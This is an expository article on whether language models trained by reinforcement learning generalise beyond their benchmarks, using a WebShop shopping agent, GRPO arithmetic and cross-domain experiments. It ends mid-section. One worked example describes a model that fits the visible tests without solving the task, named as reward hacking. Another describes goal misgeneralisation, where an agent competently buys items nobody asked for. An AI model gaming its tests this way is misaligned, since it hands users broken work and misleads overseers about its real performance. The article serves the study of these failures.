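# How well language models trained by reinforcement learning generalise beyond their benchmarks

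## How language models are trained by reward and tested on benchmarks

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at a task. A grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply RL to language models late in training, after the model has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). RL then shifts which continuations the model tends to produce. Developers usually report the effect as a higher score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Generalisation is how far that gain carries over to other tasks and to the work people want done.

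### Policies, attempts and rewards

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online store built from 1.18 million products listed on Amazon, with 12,087 written requests collected for it. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The shopper is an agent, a model that acts in steps instead of only answering. It types a search, reads the results, opens a product page, picks a colour, perhaps goes back, and finally clicks "Buy".

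The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. On a page of search results, the shopping policy might assign a 60% probability to opening the first shoe, 25% to opening the second and the rest to a new search. A language model is itself the policy, and its actions are the text it writes. Because the policy gives probabilities, the same request can lead to different purchases on different runs. One complete run, from request to purchase, is called an attempt, a "rollout" or a "trajectory". The reward is a number given to each attempt, and the grader is whatever computes it. The environment consists of the pages, the permitted actions and the grader.

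WebShop's grader is a formula:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The sneaker request contains two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit. An agent that buys a waterproof black-and-blue shoe with a hard sole for 80 dollars meets three of these four requirements, so its reward is 0.75. The type match keeps the reward low if the agent buys an obviously different sort of product that happens to share the attributes. Yao and colleagues drew the attributes from a pool of 670 short phrases mined from product texts. The reward does not depend on whether the shoe fits or falls apart in a month, and RL gives the agent no direct incentive to improve at anything the grader leaves out.

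### One training step

Much of the recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it has become the de facto choice for training on rewards that a program can check. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model being trained, to estimate how much reward an attempt should earn. GRPO replaces that estimate with a comparison of several attempts at the same task, so it does not need the second network.

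Suppose the policy makes four attempts at one task and a pass-or-fail grader scores them 1, 0, 0, 0. The group mean is 0.25. Subtracting it leaves +0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. The squares of these differences add up to 0.75; their average over four attempts is 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Dividing by it gives the successful attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.58. (Some implementations average the squares over three instead of four, which makes the standard deviation 0.5 and the advantages +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things on which the estimate depends. The signs stay the same.)

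The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make each token of the successful attempt more probable in its context, and each token of the failures less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Two restraints keep this change small. The first is a cap on the ratio between a token's new and old probability. With a cap of 20%, for example, once the probability of a token in the successful attempt has risen by a fifth, raising it further does not improve the training objective. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model before RL. DeepSeek's run sampled 64 attempts for each question, and the process repeats over many thousands of questions.

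This arithmetic matters for generalisation because it affects which tasks the model learns from. With a pass-or-fail grader and a share *p* of successes in the group, the advantage of a success is √((1 − *p*)/*p*). If half the attempts succeed, the advantage is 1. If one in 64 succeeds, it is about 7.9, so a rare success gets much more weight in the update. If all attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *RePO* (2025) links this limitation to tasks that are too simple or too difficult for the current policy. The model therefore learns from the tasks it solves some of the time, which may be a much narrower set than the list of tasks its developers publish.

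Credit is also assigned coarsely, because in the basic version every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If the successful shopper opened two irrelevant pages before finding the right shoe, those clicks become more likely too, and only averaging over many attempts counteracts this. The original formula also divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so each token in a long failure is penalised less than each token in a short one. *OR Else* describes a later variant, Dr. GRPO, that corrects a bias of this kind, which can favour longer responses even though the grader does not reward length.

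### Where the reward comes from, and what imitation does instead

No formula can score the answers to many requests, such as a request for a tactful letter of condolence. RL from human feedback (RLHF) handles such cases by training a separate reward model on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is usually assumed to be 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. A one-point lead then corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. The policy is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for RLHF in 2022, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the RL stage, according to Lambert.

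The alternative is RL with verifiable rewards, a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe. It replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and none otherwise. The function may compare a number with the known solution or run unit tests, which are small programs that execute the model's code and check its output. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) points out that the checker may also be another model, rather than a fixed rule, used to judge whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent.

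The two sources of reward have different weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, describes human preferences as noisy and prone to disagreement. Program-checked rewards are cleaner, but successes may be rare, and the checks usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. The survey treats the two as complements. That seems right, but the rewards that are easiest to trust exist only for tasks with checkable answers. This matters for generalisation because much of what people ask of language models has no such answer.

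Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers, written by people or by another model, to make it more likely to reproduce them token by token, and uses no reward. *DeepSeekMath* puts SFT and RL into one equation. SFT takes text from a fixed collection and gives every token a weight of 1, while GRPO takes text from the current policy and weights each token by its advantage, which can be negative. SFT can therefore teach a model something it would never have produced on its own, whereas RL can reinforce a good attempt only after the policy produces one. But RL also makes the model's own mistakes less likely, and SFT doesn't train on those mistakes.

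Most models are trained with both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL. The WebShop agent was first trained to imitate around a thousand recorded human shopping sessions, then trained with RL. According to Lambert, DeepSeek's R1 went through SFT, a large RL stage, more SFT on about 800,000 samples, and then more RL. In some recipes from 2026, developers train several specialist models with RL, then distil them into one. Two off-the-shelf models labelled "the RL model" and "the SFT model" therefore probably differ in many other ways too.

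### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark consists of tasks, a grader and a rule for turning grades into a score. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a programming benchmark of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. WebShop is both a training environment and a benchmark, so Yao and colleagues had to divide its requests into 10,587 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and the best version of the model, and 500 for the final test.

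This train/test split guarantees that the model did not practise on the test requests. Because Yao and colleagues split the requests at random, the average on the 500 test requests is also an unbiased estimate of the average on any further requests from the same source. The margin of error depends on the number of tasks. For an agent that succeeds on 29% of 500 requests, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. For a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 problems, it is about 4 points, which is larger than many reported improvements.

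The guarantee doesn't extend much further than this, because the held-out requests use the same catalogue, search engine, buttons and reward formula as the training requests. It also weakens each time a developer adjusts something after seeing the test score. And a split covers only the stage of training it was made for, so the test problems and their solutions may have appeared in text the model was trained on earlier. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand for this reason. Their model had been trained on much of the code hosting site GitHub, where more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from a single programming contest site.

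The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts does. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw a larger number *n* of attempts, count the *c* correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that a random handful of *k* attempts contains only failures. For the four attempts scored 1, 0, 0, 0, pass@1 is 1/4, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 1/2, and pass@4 is 1.

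Chen and colleagues interpret pass@k as the score of the best of *k* attempts, chosen by an oracle that knows the unit tests. Someone using a code-completion tool has no oracle and wants one suggestion, so pass@1 is usually nearer to what a user experiences. Pass@k is closer to a measure of what the model can solve at all. The gap between the two can be wide, and RL can narrow it by raising pass@1. If training makes a model find an answer nine times in ten instead of one time in ten, pass@1 rises sharply while pass@k for a large *k* hardly changes. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of taste, but the distinction affects what one should expect on unfamiliar tasks.

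### Four distances between training and test

When a paper reports that a trained model "generalises", the test tasks may be similar to the training tasks, very different from them, or anywhere in between. Most of the evidence comes from tests at four distances from the training tasks, and the shopping agent can illustrate all four.

The test closest to training is a new task of the same kind. After training on 10,587 requests, the agent gets one of the 500 it has not seen, and only the request changes. A habit such as "search for the material first, then the colour" works as well as before, because the search engine responds in the same way. Yao and colleagues say that a split by product category would be a harder test, because an agent trained on clothes and make-up would then have to buy furniture in the same store.

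Training and test tasks can also differ in difficulty. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) sorted WebShop requests into easy and hard ones by how well the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did over eight attempts at each. They could then train on 2,104 easy requests and test on hard ones, or train on 1,826 hard requests and test on easy ones. The buttons and the grader stay the same, but on hard requests the agent may have to search longer or look for information that would turn up at once for an easy request. The labels reflect difficulty for that one model, which may not match what a person would find hard.

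A new environment or subject changes much more. Xi and colleagues also test the WebShop-trained agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household where it acts through commands like "open", "heat" and "clean", and every invalid command gets the same reply, "Nothing happens." In another of their environments, the agent answers quiz questions with the help of a search engine and, unlike in WebShop, gets no partial credit. Very different shopping habits can earn the same high reward in one store, but only some of them help with household tasks. What counts as a new environment is a matter of convention. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, count a move from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay as in-domain and a move from shopping to mathematics as cross-domain. They add that much of the published evidence for generalisation through RL comes from in-domain moves like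 the first.

Use by actual customers is the farthest from the benchmark. Yao and colleagues tested some of these conditions by running their agents on the live Amazon and eBay sites with 100 of the test requests and no further training. The pages, stock and search engines were real, but the requests still came from the benchmark, and a person scored each purchase with the benchmark's formula. In WebShop, a paid worker wrote every request while looking at a specific product, and the price limit was always above that product's price, so a correct purchase always existed. An actual customer may want something the store does not sell, mention the most important condition last, or change their mind on seeing the price. The customer then judges the purchase by keeping or returning it, without a scoring formula, and the agent gets only one attempt with the customer's money.

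The fair baseline for measuring the effect of RL is the same model just before RL, tested on the same tasks. Without it, a score of 60 in a new environment could be a gain from 50 or a drop from 70. In the original WebShop experiments, the agent fully satisfied 28.7% of the test requests after RL. That was well above the 9.6% achieved by a fixed rule that buys the first search result, but slightly below the 29.1% that the same agent had achieved through imitation alone.

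Studies also differ in what they count as the model "before" training. Xi and colleagues measure from the publicly released Qwen models. Liu and colleagues could not measure from the released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because it almost never succeeded in WebShop. They first gave it 20 steps of RL there, which brought it to 34.4%, and used the result as the starting point for their experiments. Their results on how training in other environments affects WebShop performance therefore come from a model that had already had some training in WebShop.

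## What theory predicts when training tasks are narrow

RL maximises an average, and that average depends on both the tasks and the grader. Write *J*(*T*, *g*) for the mean grade a policy earns on tasks from a source *T* when *g* does the grading. Training raises *J*(*D*, *r*), where *D* is the training distribution (the tasks that occur in training, with their frequencies) and *r* is the training grader. People who use the model care about *J*(*U*, *u*), which has their own tasks and their own standard of success. Adding and subtracting one term splits the difference:

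*J*(*D*, *r*) − *J*(*U*, *u*) = [*J*(*D*, *r*) − *J*(*U*, *r*)] + [*J*(*U*, *r*) − *J*(*U*, *u*)]

The left bracket is the loss from changing the tasks, and the right bracket is the loss from changing the standard of success. Suppose a shopping agent averages 0.75 on WebShop's requests and 0.65, by the same formula, on requests from actual customers, and half of those customers keep what it bought. The gap is 0.25, with 0.10 from the tasks and 0.15 from the standard. Changing the grader before the tasks could give a different split, so the split is a way of accounting for the gap more than a measurement of two separate causes. The middle term is also hard to obtain in practice, because WebShop's formula needs a list of the attributes the customer wanted, and customers don't provide one.

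More varied training requests can reduce the performance lost when tasks differ from those in training, but they do little to correct a flawed standard of success. A million extra requests graded by the same formula give the agent no more reason to check whether the shoe fits. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) is an early proposal for RL benchmarks under which a single policy should be optimal on all training and test tasks. This condition can hold even if the grader ignores fit, since a shoe can both fit and match the request. It fails when the grader penalises what the customer wants. Some customers would gladly pay 92 dollars for a much better shoe than any below their 90-dollar limit, but the agent loses a quarter of the reward on the sneaker request if it buys that shoe, so training pushes it towards a worse one.

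### Many policies with the same reward

Outright conflict of this kind may be less common than indifference. If an agent faces ten yes-or-no choices that the grader ignores, it can behave in 1,024 ways that all earn the same reward. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They were writing about machine learning in general, before RL on language models became routine. Held-out test tasks normally share the grader, so they don't help much in telling these behaviours apart.

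When several policies earn the same reward in training, which one the model learns depends in large part on the starting model.

Suppose a model writes a program that is graded on a few visible tests. It can either solve the task (method A) or just fit the visible tests (method B), for instance by handling only the inputs that appear in them. Before training, the model uses A in 5% of attempts and B in 15%, and it fails in the other 80%. Both methods earn a reward of 1 in training, but in real use A succeeds 90% of the time and B 20%. The training score therefore starts at 0.20, while the success rate in real use starts at 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.075.

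Now train with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) over the trained policy's outputs. It is zero if nothing has changed. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one output to another cannot improve the total, so reward − β ln(new ÷ starting) must be the same for every output. Solving for the new probability gives

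new probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ *Z*

where *Z* is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.25, the multiplier for a reward of 1 is e⁴, or about 55, and failures keep a multiplier of 1. The weights are then 2.7 for A, 8.2 for B and 0.8 for failure, which makes the new probabilities 23%, 70% and 7%. A and B got the same multiplier, so they're still at one to three.

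| Penalty β | Training score | Real success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

Both scores rise fivefold, so the gap between them does too. In this example, training made the model much more useful, even though the training score overstates real success by more than 60 points. A wide gap therefore doesn't show that training did nothing for users.

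### What changes if the assumptions change

With a weak penalty and equal rewards, real success ends at 0.2 + 0.7*a*, where *a* is A's share of the successes before training. In the example, *a* is a quarter. If B is easier to find and starts at 35% instead of 15%, *a* drops to an eighth and real success ends at 0.29. The training score reaches 1.00 in both cases, so its final value doesn't distinguish them.

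This result is sensitive to the assumption of equal rewards. Suppose B occasionally fails the tests, so that it earns 0.9 where A earns 1. The ratio of A to B is then multiplied by exp(0.1/β). With β = 0.1, the two methods end up almost equally common and real success is 0.53. With β = 0.02, A is used 98% of the time and real success is 0.89. A small reward advantage can therefore be enough for the right method to dominate, provided the penalty is weak. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves more generally that once the reward gap between the best strategy and the runner-up is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best one.

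"Best" here means best according to the grader. If a strict time limit reduces A's reward by a tenth, then by the same arithmetic almost all the probability shifts to B, and real success can fall. Suppose a model starts with A at 30% and B at 10%, giving a real success rate of 0.29. If A earns 0.9 and B earns 1, with β = 0.02, the training score rises from 0.37 to nearly 1.00 while real success falls to 0.21. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this outcome, in which the proxy improves but the deployment target gets worse, among the ways post-training can fail.

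The formula also describes an optimum, which a real training run may not reach. If the model has one adjustable score per method, a plain gradient step raises each successful method's score in proportion to how often the policy uses it. B's score then rises three times as fast as A's, so the ratio of B to A grows. When attempts are sampled in groups of eight, two thirds of the groups also contain no A at the start, so they cannot reinforce it.

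Huang and colleagues go further and argue that GRPO and two related algorithms will very likely concentrate nearly all the probability for a given problem on one strategy, even when the strategies earn equal reward. They define a strategy as a group of attempts that training updates reinforce or suppress together, and on a set of mathematics problems these groups matched recognisable solution methods. If they are right, a long training run on the A/B example would end near 0.20 or near 0.90, depending on which method came to dominate, and 0.375 would at most be an average over many runs. Their proof assumes particular conditions on the step size and the length of attempts, which they say match ordinary practice. In their experiments accuracy eventually collapsed, which the A/B example does not allow for.

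Another assumption is that training changes how often the model uses each method but not the methods themselves. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested something close to this on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each puzzle was a chain of arithmetic steps with disguised numbers, and the model had to find either the result or the unknown starting number. Using SFT on chains of two to five steps, the researchers taught one model to reason forwards, another backwards, and a third in either direction at random. They then ran RL on chains of six to nine steps. The third model's score on these longer chains rose from 47.0% to 95.7%, mainly because it learned which method suits which puzzle. The forward-only and backward-only models ended at 58.3% and 50.8%, and no new method appeared in any of the three.

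That is good support for the view that RL reweights what the model can already do, at least at this scale and on this sort of puzzle. But RL also changed how accurate the methods were. The backward-only model improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on the puzzles with an unknown starting number. It improved only with harder practice. RL on chains of two to five steps left both single-method models somewhat worse on the longer chains than before. So A's 90% and B's 20% could both change during training, and we can't tell from the example in which direction.

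### When a few training contexts hide part of the problem

The problems discussed so far come from a flawed grader. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) showed that an agent can do worse on test tasks than on training tasks even when the grader is perfect and both sets of tasks come from the same source. The paper predates the current use of RL on language models, and its experiments use small agents in games and image tasks.

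Their opening example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so RL trains it to use the map. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it does 15 percentage points worse than it would by peeking. With enough training zoos, the map would be the better choice.

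The map shows where the otters are, so nothing is hidden from the robot in the usual sense. But many different rules for reading maps fit the training zoos equally well, and the robot can't tell which is correct. Ghosh and colleagues model this as a game, called an epistemic POMDP, in which someone draws one world at random from all the worlds consistent with the training data and doesn't tell the agent which. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of acting without seeing the whole situation; "epistemic" means that what's missing is knowledge of which world the agent is in. If the prior beliefs about possible worlds are right, the average score in this game equals the expected score at test time.

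Good play in such a game often involves hedging. In their second example an agent guesses the label of a picture and loses a point for every wrong guess until it gets the answer. Say there are two possible labels, the agent is 80% sure of one of them, and it has ten guesses:

- If it repeats its favourite every time, it loses 10 points in a fifth of cases, or 2 on average.
- If it switches after a wrong guess, it loses 0.2 on average.
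- If it cannot remember its earlier guesses, its best plan is to pick each label with probability proportional to the square root of its confidence, here two to one. That loses about 0.8.

On training pictures that the agent has learned perfectly, its first guess is always right, so training gives it no reason to learn to switch guesses after a wrong one. The standard RL agent that Ghosh and colleagues trained repeated its wrong guesses on new pictures. They also prove that a policy with the highest reward in one of the possible worlds can do arbitrarily worse than the policy that best hedges across them, and that adding generic randomness to the policy doesn't reliably fix this. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, the test score of an agent trained with PPO fell during training and ended below that of the untrained, random agent.

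It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. A language model can see its earlier attempts in its context, so it can try something else after a mistake, and before RL it has already been trained on a lot of text in which people check their work. Narrow RL could still remove the habit of checking. If product titles in the training store always state the material correctly, opening the product page to check never increases the reward, and if each click also carries a small penalty, training will remove that step. The loss would only show up in a store where titles are sometimes wrong.

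### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two ways a policy can fail in a new setting. In capability misgeneralisation, the policy acts incompetently. In goal misgeneralisation, it competently advances a high-level goal that its designers did not intend.

Every request in WebShop has a matching product, so "always buy the closest match" and "buy what the customer wants" lead to the same purchases. That would change if a customer asked for a shoe the store doesn't stock. An agent with capability misgeneralisation would fail to navigate the site, while one with goal misgeneralisation would search efficiently, compare the options sensibly and buy something the customer didn't ask for.

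In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in agents trained on Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels, designed to encourage robust behaviour. Slight changes to the games exposed it. More varied training helped because it gave the agents a chance to distinguish the reward from things that usually accompany it. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) restates the conditions under which the problem arises: either the training environment lacks diversity, or some proxy tracks the intended goal in training but not later.

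The shopping case differs from method B in the coding example, where the grader gave full reward for a bad program. That is reward hacking, which has also occurred outside experiments. In the shopping case, the grader could grade every training request correctly, because none of them separates the two goals.

A more capable agent is less likely to get lost in the menus, but it may also be better at finding something to buy when no product matches the request. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their worst expected regret instead of maximising their average reward. Regret is the best achievable reward on a task minus the reward the agent got. If one request in a thousand has no matching product, an agent that always buys loses at most 0.001 of its average reward, which training can easily leave uncorrected. Minimax training searches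 for the situations with the highest regret and trains the agent on those, so a request's rarity no longer reduces its weight. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods did better than training on average reward, but they did not always find the policy that the theory calls for. These methods also need training to be able to generate the situations that expose the wrong goal, which is doubtful when nobody has thought of them.

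### Reasons to expect transfer anyway

These arguments show what can go wrong when all we know about a policy is its training reward. We know more about a language model trained by RL, because it started with broad abilities and learned from its own outputs. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that learning this way keeps the model near its starting point.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a pass-or-fail grader, removing the starting model's failed outputs and keeping the relative frequencies of the successful ones gives the successful policy closest to the starting model in KL divergence, where a successful policy is one that always passes. This is the bottom row of the table above. They also prove that, under some regularity conditions, policy-gradient RL, which includes GRPO, reaches the closest successful policy that the model can represent, even without an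 explicit penalty. SFT has no such tendency, because it trains on example answers that the starting model may have been very unlikely to write.

If training barely changes the policy on the new task, it probably does little damage elsewhere. *RL's Razor* presents evidence for this link but acknowledges that it lacks a mechanism. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use, the RL versions kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT versions lost a good deal. In a toy task with images of digits, where the correct labels closest to the original policy could be worked out by hand, SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. Staying close to the original policy therefore seems to be what limits forgetting, and RL is one way of doing that.

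In the A/B example, always using A would serve users best, but it is the farthest of the three policies from the starting model because A was rare to begin with. Its KL divergence from that model is 3.00, compared with 1.90 for always using B and 1.61 for the one-to-three mixture. Staying close to the starting model therefore preserves its preferences along with its abilities. The mixture is the closest of the three, but in Huang and colleagues' result it collapses to a single strategy. The two proofs idealise training differently, and it isn't obvious which is closer to what happens in a large run.

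A model can also avoid forgetting without transferring anything, if its behaviour changes only on the training tasks. Predicting positive transfer requires the further assumption that RL reinforces habits the model already uses across many subjects, such as checking a result before giving it, and that the same parameters produce those habits everywhere. This seems plausible for general habits of this kind, but much less so for knowledge of where WebShop puts the "Buy" button.

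The training distribution may not be very narrow. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that large runs now train agents across roughly a million environments. That many environments should leave far fewer accidental proxies than 50 mazes did, though the benefit is smaller if most of them share one type of grader.

### The missing number

Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that every paper on an RL algorithm makes a claim about generalisation, even if only implicitly. Readers care about a benchmark gain mainly because they expect it to carry over to some other problem, which the paper usually leaves unspecified and which Vinitsky calls the "hidden challenge problem". In the notation above, a paper reports something close to *J*(*D*, *r*), and readers fill in *U* and *u* themselves. OpenAI made a similar complaint in *The generalization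 challenge*, an undated page from the era of game-playing agents, objecting that researchers were still testing RL agents on the environments they had trained on. Vinitsky suggests testing on a very large number of benchmarks, but concedes that these may also be poor proxies.

Mathematical guarantees exist, but they are hard to make useful. By Hoeffding's inequality, a policy fixed in advance will have an average reward on 10,587 random requests, the size of WebShop's training set, within about 0.013 of its true average 95% of the time. But RL chooses the policy using those same requests, so the guarantee has to cover every policy that training might have chosen. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, the simplest correction widens the margin to about 700, on a reward that never exceeds 1. If 1,000 bits were enough to describe the change RL made, the margin would be about 0.18. Smaller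 changes allow tighter guarantees, which is another reason to keep the trained model close to the starting one. These margins apply only to new tasks from the training distribution, scored by the training grader. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), from the investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Labs, is a first attempt at guarantees for RL with verifiable rewards in models of this size.

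Other theorists are trying to predict what training will reinforce. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by researchers from several laboratories, proposes a formal account of which traits become more common during RL and which training pressures are responsible. In the coding example, such an account might predict whether A or B will spread, but not how much that matters to users. With equal rewards, the real success rate of 0.375 depended on A's share of the early successes and on how often each method works in real use. A developer could estimate A's share by reading a few hundred of the starting model's successful programs. Theory cannot supply the methods' real success rates, 90% and 20%, which have to be measured with tests outside the training grader.

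## Experiments that train in one domain and test in others

Researchers can measure generalisation directly by training a model in one domain and comparing its scores in other domains before and after training. They have done this many times since early 2025, mostly with small open models, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Some report that RL generalises where SFT only memorises, while others find that the benefits of RL shrink or disappear outside the training domain.

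### New rules for a familiar task

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads both text and images, on two tasks. One is a card game in which the model must combine the values of four playing cards into an expression that equals 24. In the other, the model follows written directions through a simulation of real city streets, choosing a move at each step.

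Each task has a rule that the researchers can change. In the card task, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model trains with compass directions ("northeast") and then has to answer with relative ones ("slightly left"). The prompt always states the current rule, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

Chu and colleagues gave the model some SFT first, because RL on the original model failed when its answers were too rambling for the grader to score. They then trained one copy of the resulting model with RL (using PPO) and another with more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives the percentage of card games solved and the percentage of correct navigation steps, both under the changed rule.

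| Test with the changed rule | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL raised all four scores, by an average of 6.7 points, and SFT lowered all four, by an average of 31.6 points. More than four fifths of the difference between them therefore comes from the drop under SFT. The SFT model's score of 1.3% is far worse than picking at random from a few possible turns, so it was probably still answering in compass directions.

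RL improved scores more when the rules stayed the same and only the images changed. After training on black-suited playing cards, the score on red-suited cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with SFT. After training on routes in New York, the score in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

The RL model also practised correcting itself. After each answer, a checking program gave feedback, and the model saw its earlier answers and the feedback before trying again. With up to ten rounds, RL improved the score under the changed card rule by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 points for a single round with the same computing budget. So the advantage on new card rules came largely from combining RL with feedback and retries. RL couldn't repair a model that had already had too much SFT, which kept applying the training rule even after RL.

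### From mathematics to other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests generalisation further from the training task than a changed card rule does. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model with no instruction training, on about 47,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on coding, science, planning, conversation and other tasks. For SFT, they used solutions written by a larger model, keeping only those with correct final answers. For RL, they used GRPO and gave the grader only the correct answers.

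| Average of four benchmarks | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.) The last row covers answering questions in a conversation, following instructions, spotting false statements and common sense about time. SFT cut that average by more than half, though it taught the model nearly as much mathematics as RL did.

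Some of the gains probably overstate the improvement in reasoning. About two thirds of the RL gain on other reasoning comes from ACPBench, a multiple-choice planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Random guessing would beat 10.7 on any such test with fewer than ten options per question, so the original model was probably failing to give its answers in a usable form. SFT fixed that too, and reached 68.6. Without ACPBench, the average gain on other reasoning is 9.5 points for RL and 0.9 for SFT. Answer format is less likely to explain the gain in coding, where RL raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6 and SFT lowered it to 21.9.

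Huan and colleagues also propose a Transferability Index, which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics. A relative gain is the gain divided by the starting score, so benchmarks with very low starting scores dominate the average. ACPBench accounts for about 87% of the RL model's total relative gain on other reasoning benchmarks. A second SFT model, trained on shorter solutions, has an index of 741.5 on these benchmarks, compared with 79.6 for the RL model, mainly because it learned so little mathematics that the denominator is very small. The sign of the index is more informative than its size. On tasks that need little reasoning, the index was negative for all nine SFT models they list and positive for five of the six RL models. Most of these are public models that also differ in size, data and starting point.

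Measurements of drift agree with the idea from *RL's Razor* that RL stays close to the starting model. On instruction-following prompts, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the SFT model trained on shorter solutions. In one example, a resignation email to a boss, the RL model's reply had 14 tokens that the original model ranked differently, and an SFT model's reply had 158. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which help in a long calculation but have no use in an email. But SFT also used a learning rate fifty times higher than RL's, which alone could account for some of the drift.

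Drift inside the network is a weaker guide. Huan and colleagues reduced each layer's activity to its two main directions of variation and measured how far the centre moved. On tasks that need little reasoning, it moved almost the same distance in the RL model (36.9 units) as in the SFT model trained on long solutions (38.2), yet the RL model scored 53.2 and the SFT model 21.1. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) offers better evidence about mechanism because it reports interventions on the network as well as measurements. The paper found that SFT quickly adds specialised internal features, while RL largely preserves the existing ones. Switching off a small set of features made the RL model worse, and amplifying them in the original model improved it, including on tasks outside the experiment's training set.

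### Where the gains stop

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 public RL-trained models with the models they started from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning (medicine, law, finance and checking facts against tables). On average, RL raised scores by 2.87 points in the models' training domains and lowered them by 3.19 points in other domains.

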